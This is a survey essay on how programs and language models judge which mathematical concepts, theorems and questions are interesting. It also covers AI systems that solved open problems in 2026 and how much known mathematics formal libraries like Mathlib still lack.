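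AM depended on its user even more. Of its 43 rules for judging how interesting a concept was, 33 based the concept's interest on that of something else, such as a closely related concept, so a single hint from the user could shape much of the search.

Still, simple scores can lead to discoveries. Of the interesting number sequences that HR found, 14 were missing from the main encyclopedia of integer sequences. HR also found theorems about them, including that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, then it has a prime number of divisors. For example, 16 has five divisors, and they add up to 31.

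### Short statements with long proofs

HR scores a concept mainly on its examples and on how the program built it. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a theorem with its proof. It defines a theorem's deductive compression as the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, so a theorem with a 20-symbol statement and a 2,000-symbol proof scores 100. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very high, since it takes one line to state and well over a hundred pages to prove.

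Aksenov and colleagues count the words and symbols that people write, so the score depends on how the proof is written. Moving part of a proof into a separate lemma shortens the main proof and lowers the theorem's score. Better tactics also lower it, because `grind` counts as one word however much work it does. Counting the references in Lean's internal version of the proof can instead inflate the score, because one tactic can generate a great many of them.

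Dull theorems can have very long proofs. In an example that Aksenov and colleagues credit to Sam Buss, the statement is that a given formal system of mathematics has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols, where *k* is any chosen number. Pavel Pudlák showed that if the system is consistent and rich enough, any proof of this statement within the system needs at least roughly √*k* symbols. With *k* = 10¹⁰⁰, the statement is still short, but its proof needs something like 10⁵⁰ symbols. There is one such theorem for every *k*, and few people would care about any particular one.

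Good theorems can also have short proofs. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes is among the most famous in mathematics, and its proof takes a few lines.

### Counting uses

Other measures are based on how later proofs use a theorem, but the most-used facts are often trivial, as Mathlib's citation counts show. In *Automatic theorem discovery*, a discussion in the Lean community's chat, Mr Proof (2025) planned to search Mathlib for its most interesting lemma and invited bets. Damiano Testa bet on `Nat.add_zero`, the lemma that *n* + 0 = *n*. Mr Proof replied that it was probably infinitely useful but not at all interesting. He preferred to look for results that connect two long-separated areas of mathematics, though he recognised that both areas might be dull to begin with.

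Another remedy is to give more weight to uses by important theorems. Google's PageRank does this for web pages and also works for theorems. It models a reader who usually moves from a theorem to one of the results its proof cites, but sometimes jumps to an item elsewhere in the library. An item's score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run.

In the version that Aksenov and colleagues propose, the probability of moving from item *u* to item *v* is

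α × *w*(*u*, *v*)/*W*(*u*) + (1 − α) × *J*(*v*)/*Z*.

Here α is the probability of following a citation, *w*(*u*, *v*) is the number of times *u* cites *v*, and *W*(*u*) is the total number of citations in *u*. If *u* cites one lemma three times and another once, a reader following a citation chooses the first lemma with probability 3/4. *J*(*v*) is a score based on compression, and *Z* is the sum of those scores. Random jumps therefore favour items with high compression scores, which also raises the ranking of the lemmas those items depend on. Aksenov and colleagues leave comparing the resulting rankings with people's judgements to later work.

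*Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014) applied PageRank to lemmas from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The calculation took only about ten minutes, but it ranked large lemmas that join many facts with "and" too highly. Other proofs cite these lemmas often, presumably because each proof needs one of the facts.

Counting how often a result is used also fails for new results. Frank Ramsey published his best-known theorem in 1930 as a step in a paper about logic, and mathematicians later built a branch of combinatorics on it. Nobody could have predicted this from its citations in 1930. Colton and colleagues note that discovery programs usually have to judge a result as soon as they find it, although its interest may become clear only much later.

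### Compression

A lemma also adds to the length of the library, which a count of its uses leaves out. Suppose a lemma takes 40 symbols to state and prove, and each use shortens a later proof by 12 symbols. After *k* uses, it has shortened the library by 12*k* − 40 symbols. The library is 4 symbols longer after three uses, 8 shorter after four, and 80 shorter after ten.

This calculation handles near-copies well. If the library already has a variant that saves 11 symbols in the same places, the new lemma saves only one more symbol each time, so it needs more than 40 uses to be worth including. But trivial facts can score very highly. If *n* + 0 = *n* adds 20 symbols to the library and saves 2 at each of 10,000 uses, its net saving is 19,980 symbols.

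Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, apply the same idea to everything mathematicians could ever prove. They want a small collection of theorems from which as many provable statements as possible follow in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it lets many more statements be proved in a few steps without adding much to the collection's length. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" doesn't help, because the result is about as long as the hundred theorems.

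No one can list all provable statements, so Bengio and Whitammer accept that calculating their measure directly is impractical. They suggest that how, and how often, people use a theorem may provide a good enough estimate. This estimate has the same problems as counting uses, including that a new theorem has no record of use.

They also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising, given what the learner expected. If a learner gives a statement a 1% chance of being true and then sees a proof, the surprise is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits if the learner had given it a 99% chance. Before the learner knows the answer, the expected surprise is highest for statements that seem equally likely to be true or false. Self-play rewards similarly favor statements that a prover solves only some of the time, but they depend on finding a proof rather than guessing whether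 the statement is true.

Aksenov and colleagues measure compression in Mathlib as it stands. They replace each definition and lemma in an item with its contents, and repeat this until only Lean's most basic terms are left. The item's reductive compression is the expanded length divided by the original length. This ratio can be large even when every definition is short. In a chain of ten definitions, where the first uses a basic term twice and each later one uses the definition before it twice, the tenth expands to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, basic terms.

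Aksenov and colleagues found much the same pattern in Mathlib. The median expanded length roughly doubles with each level of dependence, while the median written length stays at around 50 to 120 words and symbols. The longest item expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. They argue that the mathematics people value is the tiny part of all possible mathematics that definitions can shorten this effectively.

This may be true of mathematics as a whole, but it is a poor guide to individual theorems. Mathlib's statement that zero is infinitesimal takes eight words and symbols, including its proof, but expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ terms. The fact is trivial, and its enormous score comes from the elaborate number system it describes. Aksenov and colleagues recognise that special cases like this add little compression of their own.

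Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, consider something interesting if it is likely to allow further progress in compression. They prove that the expected progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. A program following this idea would favour subjects where somebody has just found a much shorter description. It at least wouldn't require a new theorem to have been used already.

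### Fermat: searching for a formula

People designed all these formulas by thinking about what makes mathematics interesting. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a program search for the formula instead. Their system, Fermat, extends the ideas behind HR. It starts with a few concepts and can take three kinds of action:

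- create a definition, using one of nine rules, such as fixing the value of a variable, negating a concept or counting the objects that satisfy it;
- make a conjecture that one concept implies another, that two are equivalent, that a concept has no examples, or that its only examples are those on a given list;
- try to prove or refute a conjecture with an automatic prover.

Fermat uses a scoring function to choose which concepts to develop. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes these functions as short Python programs. The researchers run Fermat with each function, count how many known concepts and results it rediscovers, and show the model the best functions so that it can write better ones. This method is a version of FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind. The researchers' own version, EvoAbstract, also picks out useful pieces of code from successful functions so that later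 functions can reuse them.

For number theory, the researchers took 180 targets from an introductory textbook, ranging from simple properties of equality to Goldbach's conjecture. They chose another 67 for a finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work as usual. This table gives the average number of targets that Fermat reached in 60 seconds from three starting points:

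| Scoring method | Zero, "next number" and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's simplicity | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Equal mix of HR's scores | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 functions | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

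Evolving the functions clearly helped. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved functions reached more than twice as many targets as any of the others. It is hard to tell which of the two evolutionary methods is better, because EvoAbstract's score of 23.98 had a standard deviation of 10.5 across four runs. HR's simplicity score did surprisingly well for such a crude rule, and adding the other scores to it made it worse.

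The result for novelty may not mean much. HR gave a high score to a concept that sorted the examples in an unusual way. If Tsoukalas and colleagues' program used their printed formula, it instead gave a high score to a concept that sorted the examples in the same way as many others.

Starting from zero and "next number", Fermat rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. When it started from basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. But it found few of the target conjectures, and even 24 targets are only 13% of the list. The best functions often scored equality too highly, which led to many redundant statements. Runs that reached the primes had usually collected so many other concepts that they did little with the primes.

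The researchers also tested the functions on the same targets they had used to select them, so a function could do well because it suited that textbook. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the functions would recognise interesting concepts in an unfamiliar subject.

### Asking people and language models

Language models train on a great deal of writing about mathematics, so it might be simpler to ask one for a rating. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared ratings from 12 models with those from 63 people recruited online, all with some experience of college mathematics. Most of the 18 problems came from American school competitions or were adapted from them. Participants thought about each problem for at least a minute and rated how interesting it was from 0 to 100.

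The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Two random halves of the human group agreed at 0.72, so the best models predicted the average about as well as another group of people would. But the set had only 18 problems, including the control question "What is 28 + 13?", which probably made agreement easier.

The models matched the average human rating much more closely than the range of human ratings. For each problem, Mishra and colleagues measured how far the ratings in one group would have to move, on average, to match the spread of ratings in another. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. For individual models it ranged from 12.4 to 21.9, with OpenAI's o3 the furthest away. Combining o3 with three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.07. A single model may therefore be reasonable at judging how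 much people like a problem on average, but poor at judging whether some of them would love it.

The models also seemed to rate interest largely by difficulty. The squared correlation between ratings of interest and difficulty was 0.47 for an average participant and 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. A model could therefore rate a problem as interesting mainly because it looked hard, which is also one of the main faults of judging theorems by the length of their proofs.

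The researchers also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what made a problem interesting. Each possible reason, such as a simple and elegant statement, was very important to some competitors and not important at all to others. Most models gave only one or two different answers, even when the researchers asked them 50 times.

The most relevant result for automated conjecturing concerns problems written by language models. Mishra and colleagues collected 90 of these from three models, removed the invalid ones by hand and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest. The average ratings were around 60 out of 100 for all three models, so people found many of the problems interesting. But the models were much worse at predicting which ones. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings, which was not statistically significant. A model's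 agreement with people about human-written problems is therefore weak evidence that it can choose well among its own.

There is less evidence about research-level conjectures. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) reports a test in which a mathematician and Google's Gemma model independently scored the quality of 15 machine-written conjectures. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60, but with so few conjectures and only one expert, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.85, or from slight to very good agreement.

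### Learning from what mathematicians single out

Ratings are one kind of evidence of what people value, but mathematicians also show it when they name a theorem, put it on a list or mention it in an introduction.

*Flood and Harvest* gives a theoretical reason to learn from such choices. A proof checker can't tell valuable statements from trivial ones, so the program in the paper's model has to learn the difference from a growing list of valuable statements, which represents the literature.

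The model also implies a tradeoff between discovering valuable statements missing from the literature and avoiding trivial ones. Suppose the literature contains 60% of all valuable statements. In the hardest cases, a program that produces only finitely many trivial statements can be guaranteed to cover at most 30% of the valuable ones. If it may produce infinitely many, the limit rises to 70%. The trivial statements can be rare, perhaps 1,000 among the first million, but the program must keep producing them forever. These are worst-case results about the very long run, so they don't predict how many trivial statements a real system would produce.

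In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff tested several measures of interest against three kinds of choice mathematicians had made in Mathlib: 3,205 theorems marked by authors as main results of a file, theorems on four curated lists, and 1,684 named theorems. Gangloff paired chosen theorems with others from the same area that had not been chosen, and counted how often each measure ranked the chosen theorem higher, which guessing would do half the time.

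| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Height of the tree of results it depends on | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features available once proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model, given the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

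A theorem's later use was the weakest guide to whether it was singled out, and adding it to the other features made no difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge a theorem as soon as it is proved. The results also test Mr Proof's idea about connecting distant areas. Theorems whose proofs draw on several areas were more likely to be singled out, but the distance between those areas did not improve Gangloff's predictions once the number of areas was included.

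For definitions, by contrast, later use was the best guide, at 67.7%, compared with 60.9% for features available at the start and 54.9% for the language model. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by how useful they turn out to be.

Most of the successful features depend on a proof, so they can't help a program choose which unproved conjectures to work on. Gangloff also tried to predict which results in 20,144 research papers were stated in the introduction. Predictions based on features of the statement alone were correct for 52.9% of pairs, barely better than guessing. A language model was correct for 66.9%.

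Choosing between similar statements was also hard. Gangloff took 1,467 results that people had singled out and had a language model write duller variants of each, such as special cases and weaker versions. With trivial variants removed, the language-model judge picked the original 45% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing. The computed features did better at first, but only because some of them used the surrounding text, which people had written to lead up to the original. Without those features, the remaining advantage was small and mostly disappeared on new kinds of variant. Systems such as LeanConjecturer have to make this kind of choice because they produce large numbers of variations on known theorems.

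### Interesting to whom?

Even a perfect prediction of which statements mathematicians choose would not show that interest is a property of the statements. In the discussion that Mr Proof started, Scott Carnahan doubted that interest could be an objective quantity. He said his views differed substantially from his colleagues' and could depend on what he had read earlier that day.

Some of the criteria depend on the person or library. A theorem is new only relative to what the person already knows or the library already contains, and it is surprising only to someone who expected something else. Bengio and Whitammer measure a theorem's value relative to the theorems a learner already knows, and add that how well the learner has understood those theorems also matters. The length of a formal proof depends on which lemmas and tactics the library provides, but not on the reader.

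Gangloff's results suggest that mathematicians nevertheless judge interest in similar ways. Using one set of feature weights for main results, lists and named theorems kept between 91% and 99% of the improvement over guessing achieved with separate weights for each. The shared weights gave higher scores to new results whose proofs were deep, were long compared with their statements, and drew on several areas. Giving algebra, analysis and other areas their own weights did not improve the predictions.

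Individual taste had a real but small effect. Gangloff split each author's research papers into two halves and estimated from each half how the author's choices differed from the shared pattern. The two estimates agreed four to six times as closely as estimates from random papers in the same field. Carnahan can therefore be right about his colleagues even if the shared pattern explains most of what mathematicians as a group single out.

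The common pattern might reflect a shared education or the particular community that contributes to Mathlib. Gangloff therefore tried the Mathlib weights on the library of Metamath, an older proof assistant with a different logic. For theorems on a well-known list of 100, these weights ranked 76.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 77.8% for weights fitted to Metamath itself.

The Mathlib weights could pick out the Metamath theorems named after people, which are mostly substantial results like Sylow's theorems about groups. Theorems with other names are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law, *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and the weights ranked these correctly in only 41.6% of pairs, worse than guessing. A program that used this measure to choose material for a new library would tend to keep results like Sylow's theorems and leave out the elementary laws.

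## Do machines now pose research questions worth answering?

Mathematicians show that a question interests them by spending time on it. By that test, most of the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were interesting before any machine attempted them, because people had posed them and often worked on them for decades. The systems' own contribution to the choice of questions is harder to see. They can find open questions in papers, select some to attempt, turn a question into a better one, and occasionally invent one.

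### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October 2026, announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 papers in 372 groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results are complete solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The complete solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems the model received. Counterexamples account for 78 of the results, and most of the rest are general proofs. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of all the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

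OpenAI supplied the questions. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. The company published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how it worded the other questions or whether it included hints.

How OpenAI compiled its list of 4,000 is unclear, but its earlier work suggests that it relied on existing collections. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes a result from May 2026 about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI was testing the model on a set of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and this was one it solved.

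Machines may have influenced the October list. Leech and colleagues note that the results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI used this ranking or a similar one, a model helped determine which problems mattered most, though people had already posed the problems it ranked.

That history affected how mathematicians received one result in the release, a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These zeros are hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis that would make prime numbers behave very strangely. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Andrew Granville, who had spent decades trying to rule them out, found the proof "quite emotional". Within about a month, several mathematicians had posted simpler proofs, one only three pages long. An equally hard proof of an unfamiliar statement would probably have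 attracted much less follow-up work.

### Erdős problems and integer sequences

The origin of the questions is much clearer in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a Google DeepMind study by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026). The problems came from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of more than 1,200 problems posed by Erdős and his collaborators. An open-source project called Formal Conjectures had translated some of them into Lean, and the researchers tried all 353 translations that existed at the time. Their agent solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

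The researchers also took 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and had Google's Gemini model translate them into Lean. To check each translation, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that, on manual review, were correctly translated and previously unproved.

Problem 125 in Bloom's catalogue is a good example of a question worth asking. One set contains the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...), and another contains those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). The question is whether the sums of a number from the first set and a number from the second always include at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N* as *N* grows.

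Up to *N*, the first set has roughly *N*^0.63 members and the second roughly *N*^0.5, which gives about *N*^1.13 pairs. That could be enough to reach every number, but the sums leave gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. Below 243, the largest member of the first set is 121 and the largest member of the second is 85, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The agent used such near-coincidences repeatedly to prove that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero for some large values of *N*, so the answer is no.

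The agent's work also made the question more precise. The original wording asked about "density", which has several meanings, and the agent first proved one of the easier versions. People then changed the wording to "lower density", the meaning used here, and the agent solved that version too.

Tsoukalas and colleagues identify only one of the conjectures they proved as computer-generated, and it is not among the nine or the 44. The program Graffiti produced it in 1996. It concerns spanning trees, which keep just enough of a graph's edges to connect all the vertices. The conjecture relates the largest possible number of leaves, the vertices with only one remaining edge, to independent sets among a vertex's neighbours. Another program proved it thirty years later, which the researchers see as a sign that automated conjecturing and proving could work together.

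The agent does pose one kind of question itself, because it has to choose intermediate lemmas. While working on Problem 125, it proposed a lemma that its proof tool could not prove. It broke this into three smaller lemmas, and the tool proved them all. On problems where the agent failed, it often proposed a lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to.

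Quanta Magazine (2026) credits Bloom's catalogue with making Erdős's problems a central proving ground for AI companies. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a survey from August 2026, lists 50 reported AI-assisted solutions to open problems, 14 of them explicitly Erdős-related.

A problem can be on a list of open problems without being hard or important. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) concluded that the Erdős problems their system had solved were open because they were obscure, not difficult. To make a harder test, Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, then gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the others solved none. An expert's choice of problems strongly affected what this result meant.

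### Searching papers for questions

Several systems now look for their own problems in the literature. FAR, whose developers called their paper *The Problem Is the Problem*, starts from a research area instead of a list of questions. Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA fouille des milliers d’articles*, gives the numbers from a trial in combinatorics:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers at the start | 51,110 |
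| Papers in the chosen area | 5,245 |
| Possible open problems found in them | 6,453 |
| Problems still open after a check | 4,717 |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 |
| Answers that other AI agents accepted | 598 |
| Results interesting enough for mathematicians to examine | 77 |

The AI checkers rejected 43% of the new answers as incorrect, and a stricter final selection for interest then removed 87% of the rest. FAR's developers examined 15 results that they found especially interesting. All 15 were correct, though someone else had obtained one of them a few months earlier. The developers chose these 15 themselves, so the other 62 may be less reliable.

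FAR also didn't need to predict which questions were worth the effort, because it attempted all 4,717 and selected the best results afterwards. A mathematician who may spend two years on one problem can't work this way. As attempts require fewer resources, a system can make up for poor judgement by trying every question, at least when the questions already exist.

*Bolzano* (2026) describes a similar system. Language models extract questions from papers, add the definitions needed to understand them, and search for existing answers. The system spends a fixed budget on each problem and keeps full proofs, partial results and counterexamples. People then examine the most promising results. Where possible, these are assessed by the mathematicians who posed the problems, who are well placed to tell whether an answer settles what they wanted to know.

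Even finding out whether a question is open can be difficult. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a search through functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions. The search's collection of sources grew to 35,297 papers. Its records include 140 cases where the literature had already answered the question and 116 where the answer followed from published results. The searches were not exhaustive, so some of the remaining questions may have answers too.

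### Questions that programs helped to formulate

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects instead of proofs. Like FunSearch, it uses a language model to improve the best-scoring programs, which in this case construct the objects. In a search for a large set of points with no three on a line, for example, the score could be the number of points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The researchers chose the problems, and whoever writes the scoring rule largely decides the question.

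In later work on the graph reconstruction conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in combinatorics, AlphaEvolve had more influence on the question itself. Deleting one vertex of a graph, along with its edges, leaves a smaller graph. The collection of these smaller graphs, one for each deleted vertex, is called the deck. The conjecture is that the deck determines the original graph if that graph has at least three vertices. For instance, a triangle's deck is three pairs of joined vertices, while the deck of a three-vertex path is two joined pairs and one pair with no edge. The claim fails for graphs with two vertices because both possible graphs have the same deck of two single vertices.

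Tsoukalas and colleagues report that experiments with AlphaEvolve helped them formulate two variants of this conjecture for bipartite graphs and a method for rebuilding a graph from its deck. Their proof agent proved one variant, and its unfinished attempts on the method helped the researchers simplify the conjectures AlphaEvolve had suggested. Mathematicians took up machine-suggested statements in this case, but they were working with the system's developers and had started from a famous human conjecture.

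Another case from 2026 began with a question that the program Graffiti generated in the 1980s. The question interested Erdős, and in 1989 he and William Staton predicted an answer linking prime numbers to the Riemann zeta function. Randy Davila recently gave the question to Theo-Conjecture, a system in which a language model helps propose, test and revise ideas. According to FirstPrinciples' *AI system 'Theo Conjecture' solves 35-year-old math conjecture* (2026), the system proved the prediction and found an unexpected second term, presumably a smaller correction to the main estimate. Programs generated the question and extended the answer, but people twice recognised that the question was worth pursuing.

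*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) gives a system more freedom to change its goals. The system chooses intermediate questions, revises them for mathematical reasons, and records how each led to the final proof. People had posed its three main problems in 1970, 1989 and 2014. The oldest, Harold Grad's conjecture, concerns plasma inside a container, and the system proved a result for containers close to a symmetrical ring. In each case the final theorem depended on results the system reached after revising its goals.

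The same workflow started from nine already solved Erdős problems and developed new proofs, extensions and conjectures. A variant of another catalogue entry, Problem 5, led to a theorem about the values that gaps between consecutive primes, divided by their typical size, approach infinitely often. This is good evidence that a machine can choose productive follow-up questions. The work appeared only in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether other mathematicians will pursue those questions.

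A different approach is to look for the next step in a line of research. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) gives an agent one paper and tells it to follow the references back to earlier theorems and the citations forward to later ones. The agent records how the theorems build on one another, proposes conjectures that continue the pattern, and excludes any that someone has already proved or posed. For example, if successive papers had proved a result in two, three and four dimensions, the agent might propose the five-dimensional case. The reason for each conjecture is easy to see, but the method probably favours routine extensions over questions that would open a new subject.

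### Is choosing questions now the scarce skill?

Many mathematicians think that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove will matter more. Collas (2026) argues that machines now produce the part of mathematics that can be counted, such as theorems and proofs, while the real product is human understanding. Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the innovation in his most original preprint was its language, especially two definitions, one of which later helped solve a classical problem. A system that only answers existing questions would have had no reason to write those definitions.

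Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Daniel Litt in which superintelligent AIs have built a library of every possible proof, so no human can produce a new one. Litt expects mathematicians would be thrilled and start work at once. They would at least have to decide which proofs to read, since nearly all would be worthless.

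Understanding an answer can also suggest the next question, which a bare answer may not do. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports the Fields medallist Peter Scholze's comparison of some elliptic curves, a kind of equation central to number theory. A curve's rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. A curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations, and Scholze felt that mathematicians had learned nothing from them. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog, is nevertheless very excited about the future of the field.

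Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) turns part of this view into advice. It came out of a summit that Harvard held in October 2026 with thirty-two mathematicians. The report recommends that departments give credit for "the formulation of novel questions and conjectures" and for opening new research directions. It also recommends valuing the first proof of a result less, particularly if an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. This advice is evidence of what the profession wants to reward, but not of what machines will be unable to do. The report also suggests that departments might accept research statements with no future plans during the transition, which hints that people, too, are finding it hard to predict which questions will stay worthwhile.

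The opposing view is that models will learn to pose questions as they learned to prove theorems. Early in 2025, STP could solve very few undergraduate competition problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that one model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. It would have been a mistake to treat the limits of provers in 2025 as permanent. The shortage of machine-posed questions may also reflect what companies asked for, since OpenAI gave its model problems to solve and did not ask it for new ones.

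The main difficulty for this view is the lack of feedback. A prover can learn from millions of attempts because Lean can check each one. No program can check whether a question is worth years of work, and mathematicians may take decades to find out. Models could learn from what people have singled out, but Gangloff's judge had trouble picking a notable theorem from among duller variants. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) trained agents that rediscovered homology, an algebraic way of detecting holes in shapes. Even so, the paper found little evidence as of March 2026 that AI could pose interesting questions and definitions of its own.

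Results since then strengthen the case that machines can find good variants and intermediate steps. They are much weaker evidence that machines can choose a new direction for a field. A fairer comparison would be to give mathematicians a mix of human and machine questions without saying which were which, then record the ones they chose to work on and what came of them.

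## How much known mathematics is missing from formal libraries?

Formal libraries can grow without new questions, because mathematicians already know a great deal that no library contains. Nobody has a full inventory of the missing material, but people have counted how many entries on various lists of theorems, topics or papers have a formal version. The share ranges from about 20% to 100%, depending on the list.

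### Lists of famous theorems

The best-known benchmark is a list of 100 theorems from 1999. Freek Wiedijk, who did not choose the theorems, uses the web page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* to track which ones have been formalised. Anthropic completed the list in September 2026 with a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this ended a benchmark that had lasted 20 years.

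A perfect score on this list is weak evidence of how much other mathematics has been formalised. Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems rather elementary. They include the formula for the sum of an arithmetic series and the number of subsets of a set. The page underlines the difficult proofs and quotes the opinion of "John", presumably the formaliser John Harrison, that none of the others is a serious challenge given a week or two. Wiedijk also names about 40 theorems that people have complained are missing, such as Stokes' theorem, the Poincaré conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups. Many of these also have formal proofs.

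The list also counts a theorem as soon as it has been formalized in any proof assistant, so someone working with Mathlib can't necessarily cite a listed theorem. Wiedijk credits Lean's version of the prime number theorem to a project outside Mathlib, and its version of Green's theorem to Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in its own repository.

It can also be unclear what counts as formalizing a theorem. The isoperimetric theorem says that a circle encloses more area than any other closed curve of the same length, but it has many versions, some in higher dimensions. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean community's discussions, Rida Hamadani asked whether proving any one version would count. Kevin Buzzard replied that Wiedijk was very liberal about such things.

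A longer list, the 1000+ theorems project, covers theorems with their own Wikipedia entries. Wiedijk and others run it, and users of each proof assistant record what they have formalised. Bakke's *1000+ theorems* (2025) does this for an Agda library, starting with Bézout's lemma and the binomial theorem. A blank entry can mean that nobody has formalised the theorem or only that nobody has recorded it. In Zulip Chat Archive's *1000-plus theorems project* (2024), Floris van Doorn said that the project had barely started and that the Lean side wanted some infrastructure before adding entries in bulk. The shorter list can also be out of date. In November 2024, Lean users counted 80 of its 100 theorems as done, while Wiedijk's page still showed 76.

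A list based on Wikipedia is less arbitrary than one person's top 100, but it favours theorems with names. Most research results and nearly all the lemmas that mathematicians use every day have no entry.

### Undergraduate topics and research papers

Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate degree, so its community can list the topics it still lacks. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Project inspirations*, a page for students looking for something to formalise, links to this "extensive list". Turning the list into a percentage would be misleading, because one topic may need a single lemma and another a whole new chapter. The list also doesn't cover research mathematics.

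Another approach is to compare Mathlib with arXiv, where mathematicians post most of their papers. Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems in June 2026, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Mathematicians have posted hundreds of thousands of papers on arXiv. If 400,000 papers contained five theorems each, that would be two million theorems, about seven times Mathlib's count.

Mathlib probably contains far less than a seventh of arXiv's theorems, because most of its own are textbook results or small facts such as 0 < *n*!, which no one would present as a theorem in a research paper. The arXiv total includes restatements of the same theorem and some false theorems. Subtracting one total from the other doesn't estimate the remaining work, because formalising a single published theorem can take dozens of new declarations.

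### Why missing definitions matter most

People can work around a missing proof. They can state the theorem, write `sorry` and use the result in later arguments until somebody proves it. Without a definition, they can't even make the statement. These schematic lines show the difference:

```
theorem useful_result : StatementA :=
  sorry      -- no proof yet, but the claim is clear

def cycleClass : Subvariety X → Cohomology X :=
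  sorry      -- no definition yet, so this could be any such map
```

A theorem about the second item would type-check, but it would be about an unspecified map, not the one that mathematicians mean.

AI systems can often write a formal proof once they have a good formal statement. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses, and was designed to avoid theorems that Mathlib already covers directly. Human experts wrote each statement in Lean, with all the definitions it needed. The AI systems also received a proof in ordinary language. With a budget of $200 per task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281, or 82%. It often had to build the surrounding theory first. Of its successful solutions, 73% introduced new definitions, and 94% of the proof code was in supporting declarations rather than the main proofs.

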